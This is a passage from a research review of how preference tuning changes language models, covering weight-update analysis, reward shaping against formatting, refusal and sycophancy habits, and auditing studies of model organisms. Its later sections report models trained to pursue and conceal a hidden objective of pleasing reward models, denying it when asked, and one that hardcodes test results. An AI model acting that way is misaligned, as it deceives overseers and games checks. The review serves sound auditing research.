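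The better-supported results suggest that tuning affects different parts of the network for different behaviours. DPO's effect on toxicity involves neurons throughout the network, while six middle layers account for most of the later increase in cue-following.

One can also study the weight changes directly. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, trained models with LoRA and used singular value decomposition to write each matrix's change as

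ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …,

with the largest terms first. Each term reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output, with strength sᵢ. LoRA allowed at most 64 terms. The researchers call the largest 16 the head (nothing to do with attention heads) and the rest the tail.

In all 12 combinations of model, algorithm and data tested, a few terms grew much larger than the others, but the smaller ones didn't vanish. The update's effective rank would be 64 if all the terms were equally strong and 1 if there were only one. In the main run it started at 43.6, fell to 41.5 and ended at 42.0, so by this measure the update is far from a single steering vector.

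To see what each part does, they used DPO to train one model on mostly simple artificial tasks and another on artificial tasks that need several steps. They then loaded only the head or only the tail into the original model. The table gives accuracy on tasks like those in training, on less familiar tasks and on tasks designed to expose shortcuts.

| Weights loaded | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Shortcut tests |
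|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.1% | 8.6% | 32.9% |
| simple tasks: full update | 22.6% | 6.3% | 50.6% |
| simple tasks: head only | 0.7% | 4.8% | 21.2% |
| simple tasks: tail only | 15.7% | 8.9% | 31.9% |
| several steps: full update | 21.0% | 1.3% | 46.0% |
| several steps: head only | 2.6% | 17.5% | 45.4% |
| several steps: tail only | 15.9% | 8.3% | 29.9% |

The head of the update, its largest 16 terms, has a large effect when applied alone, while the tail alone does almost nothing. Zhang, Jin and colleagues describe the head's effect as the dominant part of the change in behaviour. But on familiar tasks the head alone mostly does damage, bringing accuracy close to zero, whereas the full update raises it. What the model learned about these tasks evidently depends on both parts together.

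Restricting the update during training gave similar results. Keeping only the head recovered some of the improvement on familiar tasks but worsened performance on unfamiliar ones. Keeping only the tail produced exactly the original model's average scores. However, a LoRA update starts at zero, so deleting its 16 largest terms after every step may have prevented any learning. If so, the result is weak evidence about what the tail can do.

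These experiments used only LoRA and didn't include SFT updates for comparison, so it is unclear whether the division into a head and a tail is specific to preference tuning or a general property of fine-tuning. As the researchers say, the division also doesn't identify the circuits that produce the behaviour.

### What this implies for the learned objective

If tuning mostly adjusts existing mechanisms, a trait can become stronger in the finished model without the model having learned it from the preference labels. A developer who finds sycophancy after preference tuning therefore can't conclude that raters rewarded it, and removing flattering responses from the data may not help. To find where the sycophancy came from, the developer would need to test the model before and after each training stage, in a format that both versions can handle.

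It also becomes riskier to describe the result as a goal, for example by saying that a model agrees because it "wants to please the user". Gemma-2-2B often agreed even with a user who suggested an option after admitting "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong". It picked the suggested option on 71% of questions, compared with 14% without the cue. Someone trying to please this user would have little reason to agree, so the behaviour looks more like copying a salient answer from the prompt, at least in multiple choice.

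Such a mechanism can be useful, so removing it can also remove its benefits. When Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma's attention to the cue to a tenth of its usual strength, they eliminated 75% of the caving caused by wrong suggestions, but also 76% of the improvement from correct ones.

The toxicity results imply that DPO can teach a model to avoid certain outputs without teaching it anything like a rule against them. The model's good behaviour then depends on its activations staying out of the regions that produced toxic text before tuning, and an unusual prompt or a little further training might bring them back. Lee and colleagues see this as a possible explanation of why jailbreaks work, although they restored the toxic behaviour by editing weights, not by writing prompts.

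These results don't rule out that preference tuning also builds new mechanisms. The studies tested whether mechanisms that exist before tuning survive it, which is a poor way to discover new ones. The attention swap left between 27% and 39% of the difference in cue-following unexplained. Researchers using crosscoders also found features in chat models that seem to be missing from the pretrained versions, though some of these may not be new.

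## If a feature is removed from the training signal, does the model stop learning it?

If preference labels reward formatting, removing that reward and retraining should produce a model that formats less. Retraining is therefore a good test of the attributions in earlier sections, most of which come from comparing data or activations, or from changing a model after training. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the attribution could be wrong, the intervention could have missed part of the feature, or other features could have taught the same habit. For example, when Ferrao and colleagues retrained their adapter without style features, it still achieved most of its original reduction in loss.

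Bhalla and colleagues ran a broad set of such tests. They used SAE features to find which concepts the Dolci preference data reward, then tried to cancel some of these concepts during DPO.

### Four ways to cancel a concept

The ideal result of preference tuning multiplies the starting policy by exp(r/β). Suppose that the reward is the sum of an unwanted part, λs(x, y), where s measures how strongly a response expresses some concept, and a remainder r₀. Then

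π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r₀(x, y)/β) · exp(λs(x, y)/β).

The last factor makes the trained model favour the concept. If s is 1 for responses with bold text and 0 for others, and λ and β are both 0.1, training multiplies the odds of bold text by e, or about 2.7. Each of the four methods either removes this factor from the reward or supplies it from elsewhere, so the model doesn't need to learn it.

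Reward shaping subtracts the unwanted part, replacing r with r − λs. DPO has no explicit reward, so Bhalla and colleagues add an offset inside the loss:

L = −log σ( m + λ[s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)] ),

where m is the policy's margin in implicit reward. The sign is positive because the offset now explains part of the label, which leaves less for the policy to explain. Suppose that only the chosen response has bold text and the offset is +1. At the start of training m is 0, and the pair's effect on the weights is proportional to σ(−1), or 0.27, instead of 0.5. If only the rejected response has bold text, the offset is −1 and the figure is 0.73. When the scores stay fixed during training, as they did in the refusal experiments below, the offset changes how much each pair counts but not the direction in which it pushes the weights. Reward shaping can therefore only use contrasts that the dataset already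 contains.

Data filtering removes the pairs or individual tokens in which the concept explains the preference, so the concept should no longer predict the label in the remaining data.

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the prompt during training that asks for the concept, such as "Use emoji liberally". If the instruction makes responses with emoji more likely by about the right factor, the policy already fits the part of the labels that depends on emoji. In the formatting experiments, only the policy saw the instruction, and the reference model saw the original prompt. After training, the developer drops the instruction, and the extra emoji should disappear.

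Steering during training works in the same way, but adds the concept's direction to the policy's activations instead of adding words to the prompt.

Inoculation and steering both depend on the model keeping the rest of what it learned once the prompt or added direction is removed. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by using supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capitals, under the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, rewarded responses that were both playful and brief. When the prompt asked for brevity, the model learned almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. In one other case, the prompt elicited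 a trait too strongly, and training reduced the trait rather than leaving it unchanged.

An inoculated model may still have learned the trait. Tan and colleagues also trained models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Inoculation largely prevented this misbehaviour under ordinary prompts, but a system prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still trigger it.

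All of this assumes that the concepts in the reward are statistically independent. If bold text and tables usually appear together, a score for bold text partly measures tables, and subtracting that score from the reward also removes some of the reward for tables.

### Traits planted in 5% of the data

Bhalla and colleagues first studied traits they had added to the training data themselves, so they knew what the data rewarded. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, refusing to take sides on contested questions, and using the word "goblin" in answers. For about 5% of Dolci's preference prompts, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a new pair of responses, a chosen one with the trait and a rejected one without it. It also rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers to show the trait, because when the starting model rarely showed a trait, DPO could not teach it without harming the model's other abilities.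 After SFT and DPO, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in half of its answers to benchmark questions.

Reward shaping, inoculation prompting and steering substantially reduced the traits, though the amount varied by trait and method. Filtering was less reliable. The researchers filtered individual words because removing every planted pair would have restored the original data, but a trait like formality is spread over a whole response.

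These were favourable conditions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted responses and the examples used to find each trait's direction, and the resulting detectors were almost perfect on held-out examples. The two responses in a planted pair also differed mainly in the trait, so the independence assumption was roughly true by design.

### One formatting habit at a time

Formatting is a harder test because the habits come from the real data. DPO on Dolci makes the Llama model use more bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of these at a time, then counted all five with text searches, which avoids relying on another model's judgement. Their measure is

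recovery = (rate after DPO − rate with the intervention) / (rate after DPO − rate after SFT).

For example, if 20% of answers had bold text after SFT and 60% after DPO, an intervention that brought the rate down to 30% would have a recovery of 75%.

Reward shaping and token filtering worked best, generally with little loss of accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. But targeting one attribute usually reduced the others too. Token filtering based on a linear probe behaved as if the probe detected style in general.

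Intervening on SAE features was more selective but reduced formatting less overall. Bhalla and colleagues think both results occurred because an SAE splits style into many narrow features. They used a single feature for each attribute, so an intervention on "bold text" would miss any bold text that other features represent.

The spillover could mean that the model learns one concept of style, but there are at least two other explanations. First, if chosen responses with tables also tend to contain bold text, removing those responses weakens the reward for both, even if the model represents the two separately. Second, the detectors were imperfect. On held-out text, the linear probe's F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.67 for bold text and 0.60 for tables. SAE features were more selective with the same data and model, which suggests that some of the spillover comes from the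 detectors. However, a weaker intervention should also spill over less.

### Refusals in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters

The audit had linked the fall in refusals after DPO to preference pairs that reward unsafe compliance. To counteract it, Bhalla and colleagues subtracted the SFT model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful prompts, which gave them a direction, and scored each response by how far its activations pointed that way. For filtering, they dropped the pairs in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one. For reward shaping, they reversed the sign of the offset so that training favoured refusals.

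In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of harmful responses on safety benchmarks and the second is the percentage of harmless requests the model complied with. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on the Tulu 3 preference data, and the others were trained on Dolci.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Steering | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 5.9 / 82.0 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
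| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 9.4 / 91.6 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100 | 11.6 / 99.6 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 17.9 / 98.4 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

The filtering result is the clearest confirmation of an earlier attribution. Dropping 5% of the pairs brought harmful responses back to the SFT level in Llama and below it in the other three models. The paper's table doesn't include a run that dropped 5% at random, but that seems unlikely to have had a similar effect.

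Reward shaping went further and made every model much safer than it was before DPO. Bhalla and colleagues say it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping other refusals low. But in their figures, three of the four models with reward shaping complied with fewer harmless requests than the SFT model, whereas filtering kept compliance above the SFT level in all four. A likely reason is that the score measures refusal itself, whether or not the request is harmful.

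Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers left it out of these results. For the steering results in the table, they steered the policy away from refusing while it processed a selected subset of the chosen responses, so that training would have to push harder towards refusal. This made the refusal direction less effective at steering the finished model, even when recomputed after training. Training may have compensated for the intervention instead of strengthening refusals. Adding the refusal direction to rejected responses worked better, and reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's harmful responses to 8.8%.

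### Habits that appear only in certain contexts

The audit had also found four narrower habits that grew after DPO. Bhalla and colleagues tried filtering or reward shaping on each, using 100 test prompts per habit.

| Habit | SFT | DPO | Best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| naming the benchmark a question describes | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| questionable fan fiction (rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| invented links on sensitive topics (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
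| praising the user in physics (rating) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

All four figures fell, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. The physics intervention undid 44% of DPO's increase, compared with 15% for links, but the physics result could be due to chance.

Filtering mostly failed even for links. The filter removed 9,732 pairs because the chosen response contained a web address, yet the model still invented almost ten times as many links as before DPO. Unless the filter missed a lot of links, most of the increase didn't come from pairs with links in the chosen response. Blank and colleagues' explanation of sycophancy might apply here too. If the large model that wrote many of the chosen responses is more likely to add links than the small one that wrote the rejected responses, DPO could pass on this tendency through pairs that contain no links. Testing this would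 require measuring how often each model invents links.

One filter removed prompts that mentioned flatulence, a recurring theme in the fan fiction, but these prompts made up only 0.1% of the preference data. Similar stories are much more common in the SFT data. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to write them, and that pairs rewarding other kinds of fan fiction strengthened this tendency.

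### Why general sycophancy barely changed

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy in general, which they measured by averaging 15 tests. Reward shaping returned sycophancy to roughly its SFT level, and giving the shaping more weight lowered reasoning accuracy without reducing sycophancy further.

The SFT model was already quite sycophantic and DPO had added little to that, so the intervention had little to cancel. Reducing sycophancy below the SFT level would require preference pairs that teach the model to be less sycophantic. Reward shaping can give such pairs more weight but can't create them, and Dolci seems to contain few.

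The average could also hide the kind of sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found. Only one of the 15 tests includes the question "are you sure?", and a 20-point rise on that test would raise the average by just over one point.

Reward shaping was much better at amplifying traits than at removing them. Bhalla and colleagues made the model more playful in general, although the strongest setting lowered average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by 10.7 percentage points. They also made it more poetic by changing the reward only on about 6,400 pairs (2.4% of the data) whose chosen response was creative writing. This raised its rating on a creative-writing benchmark by 40 Elo points without reducing reasoning accuracy. They conclude that the failures came from a lack of data rather than a basic limitation of reward shaping. This is plausible, but strengthening one trait and removing another are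 different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

### Reversing votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues ran a similar test on human votes from Chatbot Arena. One of their SAE features marks pairs in which voters preferred compliance with a toxic request to a refusal. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels on up to 1,000 pairs where this feature was most active, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model. The swap raised accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so the reward model trained on the original labels strongly preferred unsafe answers. Scores on the other sections did not change significantly.

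This shows that a small, identifiable set of votes has a large effect on safety, and that one can change this effect without changing much else. But swapping a label trains the reward model toward the opposite preference, so deleting the 1,000 pairs would be a closer test of what happens when the preference is absent. The experiment also tested only the reward model, so we don't know how much safer a policy trained against it would be.

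When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's chatbot ratings using the same swaps, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points.

### Correcting a preference model in words

Another option is to describe what a preference model has inferred and let people correct it, rather than editing the data. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) does this for models of individual people's choices. A language model lists reasons for choosing one option over another and groups them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. It then compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the matching direction in a text-embedding space. The preference model has one weight per dimension, fitted to a person's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. After each choice, the person sees three of the model's inferences and can correct them, which pulls the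 weights towards the corrected values.

In one test, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, each making 20 choices. Using the named dimensions instead of random directions improved predictions of held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. But for films, the directions along which the options varied most did about as well, so the gain there may not depend on the dimensions being meaningful.

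Corrections improved the predictions further in three of four tests. For dilemmas, accuracy rose by 4.5 points when people could only keep or remove an inference and by 2.3 when they could change its strength. For films, changing the strength added 2.6 points, but keeping or removing inferences made no significant difference. Participants still preferred the film profiles with those keep-or-remove corrections, so a description of someone's preferences can seem right to that person without making the model more accurate.

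Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived 15 dimensions for responses written by language models, including conciseness, structure, clarity and depth, but did not test them on people. These dimensions captured only 6.2% of the variation between responses, compared with 15% to 17% in the other domains. They also overlapped much more. On average, the other 14 predicted 46% of the variation in each dimension, compared with 10% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

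### Does the objective divide into separate concepts?

This overlap is a problem for the formula behind all four methods, which treats the reward as a sum of independent terms. The approximation seems good enough for refusals, since filtering restored them while preserving most of DPO's accuracy gains. It also works fairly well for formatting as a whole, but less well for bold text or tables alone. It works worst for habits that combine a topic with a manner of responding, like flattery in answers about physics.

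Bhalla and colleagues propose replacing the flat list of concepts with a hierarchy, though they haven't yet built such a method. For example, style would include Markdown, which would include tables and bold text. A developer could then penalise tables while protecting the rest of Markdown, or discourage agreement with false claims while preserving politeness.

Such a hierarchy could come from the data, the detectors or the model, and the experiments so far don't show which. Researchers could test this by planting bold text and tables in different pairs, so that neither predicts the other, and then filtering out the pairs with bold text. If the model also used fewer tables than it would after losing the same number of random pairs, the link would have to come from how the model learns.

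## Can these methods recover an objective that was planted on purpose?

Retraining a model without a particular trait can show whether the data taught that trait, but only if somebody has already thought of it. Nobody has a complete list of what training taught an ordinary model, so nobody can tell what a method has missed. Researchers therefore also try their methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known quirk. They test whether an investigator who doesn't know the quirk can find it.

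How much a success shows depends on whether the investigator really starts without the answer, and on how closely the planting resembles ordinary training.

### A reward simple enough to write down

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to make three small language models write positive film reviews. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). Each text's reward was the sum of its words' ratings divided by five, capped at 10 in either direction. The researchers therefore knew the correct value for every word on the list, and they tried to recover these values from the tuned models' activations.

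They first trained sparse autoencoders on the five MLP layers that tuning had changed most. Then they compared sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the distance between the autoencoders' outputs for "great" and "okay" to estimate how much the model had learned to favour "great". For "awful", they used the negative of its distance from "okay". Finally, they trained a linear probe to predict these estimates and compared its predictions with VADER's ratings.

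The probes ranked the words poorly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.023, 0.042 and 0.093 for the three models. Marks and colleagues call 0.093 a high correlation, and it is the only statistically significant one, but it means that the probe put only about 55% of word pairs in the right order. The probes gave the right sign to between 76% and 92% of words, but this is weak evidence about what the models had learned, because the researchers had put the signs into the training labels.

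They also used DPO to tune models on HH-RLHF or on data that rewards toxic responses. For these models, the probes only had to tell whether a text was of the kind the feedback favoured, and they were right at least 99.8% of the time. But a model can represent differences between harmful and harmless texts without any preference tuning, as Lee and colleagues' toxicity probe showed in GPT-2. Running the new probes on the untuned models would show how much of that accuracy comes from the feedback.

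### A hidden aim of pleasing reward models

In 2025 Samuel Marks (not the Luke Marks who led the first study) and colleagues set a harder problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to believe 52 false claims about what reward models score highly, and to act on those claims. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They then trained the model to conceal what it was doing. Its hidden aim was to get high scores from reward models, an extreme version of something preference tuning might teach by accident.

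*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated a model with a planted objective without knowing what it was, and three of them found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active. So people can use features to find a hidden objective. But the exercise also involved other techniques, so the result doesn't show whether the teams would have succeeded without the features.

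Asking the model directly doesn't reveal the planted objective. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that an open copy of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, admitted to exploiting reward models 0% of the time when asked.

Comparing the copy's outputs with those of the original Llama model reveals a surprising amount, even without looking inside either. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran both models on ordinary web text. At each position they computed

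Δ(v) = tuned model's logit for token v − original model's logit for token v,

where a logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. They took the tokens whose logits had risen most at each position and counted how often each one appeared in these lists. Their recommended settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each and the top 100 tokens.

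Variants of "AI" filled the first four places in the final list, followed by "Kotlin", a programming language. "Chocolate" and several chemical elements also ranked highly. Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, but they already had the list of beliefs. An auditor without it would see "Kotlin" and still have to discover the model's belief that reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code. Even so, the method needs so few resources that anyone who claims features are necessary for this job should first show that features perform better.

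### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Human auditing games are hard to repeat because the teams can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

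The researchers made four versions of each behaviour. They instilled it with either example conversations or fictional documents describing a model that behaves this way, then trained the model not to confess, using either SFT or the preference method KTO. In each run, the agent investigated one target and then made ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text outside the chat format. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of target.

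Tools that use the model's internals helped in some cases. One target was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which had shown it features for AI governance and criticism of government. But two of the tools that don't use internals reached 15 of 16. Another target cheated on coding problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE showed the agent a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

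A tool can produce relevant evidence that the agent fails to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The weak SAE result may therefore be partly due to the agent, since a stronger model might have recognised the clue about programming contests. The researchers expect the gap between raw and packaged tools to narrow as agents improve.

The training method mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on targets that had learned from documents and had SFT against confessing, but 22.2% on those that had learned from conversations and had KTO. On KTO-trained targets, tools that read or change the model's internals lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone. However, the researchers used KTO mainly for concealment, after instilling the behaviour by SFT, so these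 results don't show how hard it is to find something that a model originally learned from preferences.

### Narrow training leaves an obvious mark

The documents may have made AuditBench's easier targets *too* easy. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that training on a single subject changes a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with that subject. (Some of them also worked on the study of false chat-only features in crosscoders.) For each of the first five tokens in 10,000 random texts, they calculated

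δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ),

where h′ⱼ is the tuned model's middle-layer activation at token j and hⱼ is the original model's. This needs no sparse autoencoder.

The researchers interpret each resulting vector by converting it into the tokens that the model associates with it and by using it to steer the tuned model. One model had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

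The researchers gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 model organisms. The agent identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases when it asked the models five questions, and in 82% when it asked none. An agent without the readings identified the subject in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues explain this as overfitting. If every training text is about baking, the model can lower its loss with a constant bias towards baking. To test this, they replaced the component of the tuned model's activation along δ with the original model's. Loss on the training texts rose in all three models they tested. Loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, as expected if the constant bias had been hurting the model elsewhere.

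If this explanation is right, varied training data should leave less of a trace, and it did. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably name the subject. Kocher and colleagues' comparison of logits worked better on mixed data, even with twice as much unrelated text as quirk data. The kind of broad tuning that produces a chat model left little or no trace.

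This last result is the most relevant to preference tuning, and it is a reason for caution about the other 33. An auditor who used this method on an ordinary chat model could find nothing even if training had changed the model a great deal.

### A crosscoder that looks for differences

Crosscoders have a different problem with narrow training, because they learn mainly what the two models share. Suppose activations have a squared length of 100, and tuning adds a vector with a squared length of 4 on one token in a hundred. Ignoring the change adds only 0.04 per token to a crosscoder's average squared error, so it will usually use its limited features for something else.

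Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the training loss for the difference itself:

‖(h′ − h) − [f₁(d′₁ − d₁) + f₂(d′₂ − d₂) + …]‖².

As before, fᵢ is a feature's strength, and dᵢ and d′ᵢ are its directions in the original and tuned models. Anything the two models share cancels in h′ − h, so the change is no longer a tiny part of the target. The researchers also reserve a fifth of the dictionary for shared concepts and leave it out of the sum, so that those features can't account for the difference. The training text includes responses from both models, since the effects of tuning are likely to show up there.

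Researchers tested these methods on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each one, they took the three features most specific to the tuned model and checked whether steering with them changed the planted behaviour and whether the texts that activated them matched it. Delta-Crosscoder produced a suitable feature for all ten, an earlier crosscoder with reserved shared features for six, and two standard BatchTopK crosscoders for at most five each.

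The method also passed a check for false alarms. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model, no feature stood out as specific to either one.

Finding all ten is impressive, but the researchers knew what to look for. They judged whether a feature matched the intended behaviour, which is easier than inferring the behaviour from the feature. By default, they included the model organism's fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training set when it was available, though they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

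Results were more modest in a blind comparison, where GPT-5.2 had to infer the purpose of the training from five texts that activated a feature and two steered responses. Its scores were about the same as the best published scores for Minder and colleagues' averaged differences on three kinds of model organism, and lower on the cat-loving model. So a sparse dictionary can match simple averaging on narrow fine-tunes without an agent questioning the model, but these tests don't show that it finds more than averaging does.

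Several of the recovered directions also worked in the untuned models. Steering an untuned model along one of them made it give harmful advice. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning often makes a model rely more on abilities it already had.

### The same quirk, planted in seven ways

To test how much these results depend on the way researchers build their model organisms, Szablewski and colleagues planted the same quirk with different kinds of training. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They built 61 models from versions of OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with about 1 billion parameters.

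Six of the seven training methods start from a finished chat model and train it on example conversations, documents or DPO pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, is much closer to how a developer might teach a quirk by accident. The researchers repeated OLMo 2's original DPO stage of 378,301 preference pairs after changing or adding less than 2.5% of the pairs. For the Italian food quirk, they rewrote the chosen responses in about 1.2% of the pairs to favour Italian dishes.

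A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until the versions of each quirk were about equally strong. In the integrated OLMo models, the quirk appeared in about 31% of relevant answers for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 81% for submarines. AuditBench doesn't match its models in this way, so differences in the strength of the behaviour could explain some of the differences between its training methods.

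The quirks were nonetheless very unequally visible. The table shows how often an investigator identified the quirk with the help of an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The last three rows are for models that learned a quirk by SFT on the outputs of another model that had it. (In the second row, "all trained directly" includes the integrated models.)

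| Models | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| all trained directly | 41.1% |
| all taught by another trained model | 16.3% |
| taught by a model with separate DPO training | 6.0% |
| taught by an integrated DPO model | 4.8% |

With either activation oracles or steering, integrated DPO was the hardest or second-hardest version to read for essentially every quirk and both base models. The Italian-food quirk was an exception when the researchers converted activation differences directly into tokens. One likely reason for the general pattern is that they compared each model with one from before its quirk training. For integrated DPO, that difference presumably includes everything the DPO stage taught, and the quirk is only a small part of that.

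The other methods had no stable ranking. A way of planting that made one quirk easy to read could make another hard to read, and switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed the order. Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide the quirk either. In eight comparisons on OLMo with activation oracles, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and no different in any meaningful way in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' results. In their experiments, mixing sometimes weakened the false belief itself, especially in one small Llama model, so part of the effect they saw may have come from a weaker belief.

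These differences probably aren't due to chance in training. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders, and the scores barely changed. They didn't have the resources to repeat this for the other quirks, which are easier to detect and whose scores could therefore vary more.

### Why the sparse autoencoder results were left out

Szablewski and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders on 12 of the Gemma models, but found so little valid signal that they kept the results out of the main comparison. They ran each model on 50 general questions, took the features that had increased most compared with the original Gemma, and asked a language model how many of those features' labels related to the quirk.

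A few labels will seem relevant by chance, so they estimated a noise floor by having the judge for one quirk assess models that had the other quirk. Only one of the 12 models scored above the floor, with 6.2% of features judged relevant against a floor of 5.7%. The test was generous because the judge knew which quirk to look for.

The features helped somewhat when the questions were about military topics, and all five submarine models scored above the noise floor. But to ask those questions, an auditor would need to already suspect that the quirk concerned the military. For the Italian food quirk, even questions about food hardly helped.

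This result is much weaker than Delta-Crosscoder's, and the two studies used different kinds of dictionary. Szablewski and colleagues used a ready-made SAE at one late layer, with about 16,000 features and existing labels for them. It had not been trained on the quirky models, so it may lack features for what tuning changed. Delta-Crosscoder learns a new dictionary for each pair of models. Nobody has yet reported trying it on the integrated DPO models, an obvious next experiment since their weights are public.

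### What to expect after ordinary preference tuning

Integrated DPO is the closest of these tests to ordinary preference tuning, but the differences could make real objectives harder or easier to find.

Objectives that nobody planted could be harder to find. Somebody wrote the altered pairs to display the quirk, whereas the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced to Dolci came from another model's habits and doesn't show in any single pair. The lower rows of the table are a bad sign for such cases, since those models also learned their quirks from another model's writing, and the quirks were mostly very hard to recover. The parallel isn't exact, because those models learned by SFT and their teachers' outputs did show the quirk.

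On the other hand, a trait that the labels reward throughout a dataset, such as structured formatting, could be much easier to detect than one rewarded in only 2.5% of the pairs. A developer also has the checkpoint from just before DPO, and Szablewski and colleagues found that methods generally work better with such a reference model. Results may also differ in larger models, but none of these studies planted a quirk in a large model during preference fine-tuning.

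For now, failing to find a hidden quirk is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose a method detects a quirk from DPO 11% of the time, roughly the rate for integrated DPO in the table, and never raises a false alarm. If we initially thought there was a 50% chance of a hidden quirk, we should still think there is a 47% chance after the method finds nothing.

The methods work better when somebody already has a suspicion to test. Bhalla and colleagues built their detectors from examples of each planted trait, and the submarine features stood out once the questions were about the military. It therefore seems sensible to look for suspicious patterns in the preference data first, then examine the model's features on prompts related to those patterns. For habits that aren't visible in the preference pairs, like the sycophancy from Dolci, auditors would also need to test the models that wrote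 the responses.

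## How far can sparse features be trusted as units of explanation?

Most of the studies so far used one sparse autoencoder per model and treated its features as the concepts that tuning strengthened or weakened. But the autoencoder is itself a trained network, so its features depend on its random starting weights, size and training text as well as on the model being studied, and someone then has to name them.

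### One model, many dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched each feature in one SAE to a unique feature in the other, and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. On a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, they shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run. Some of these were easy to interpret, so a single run can miss concepts that another finds.

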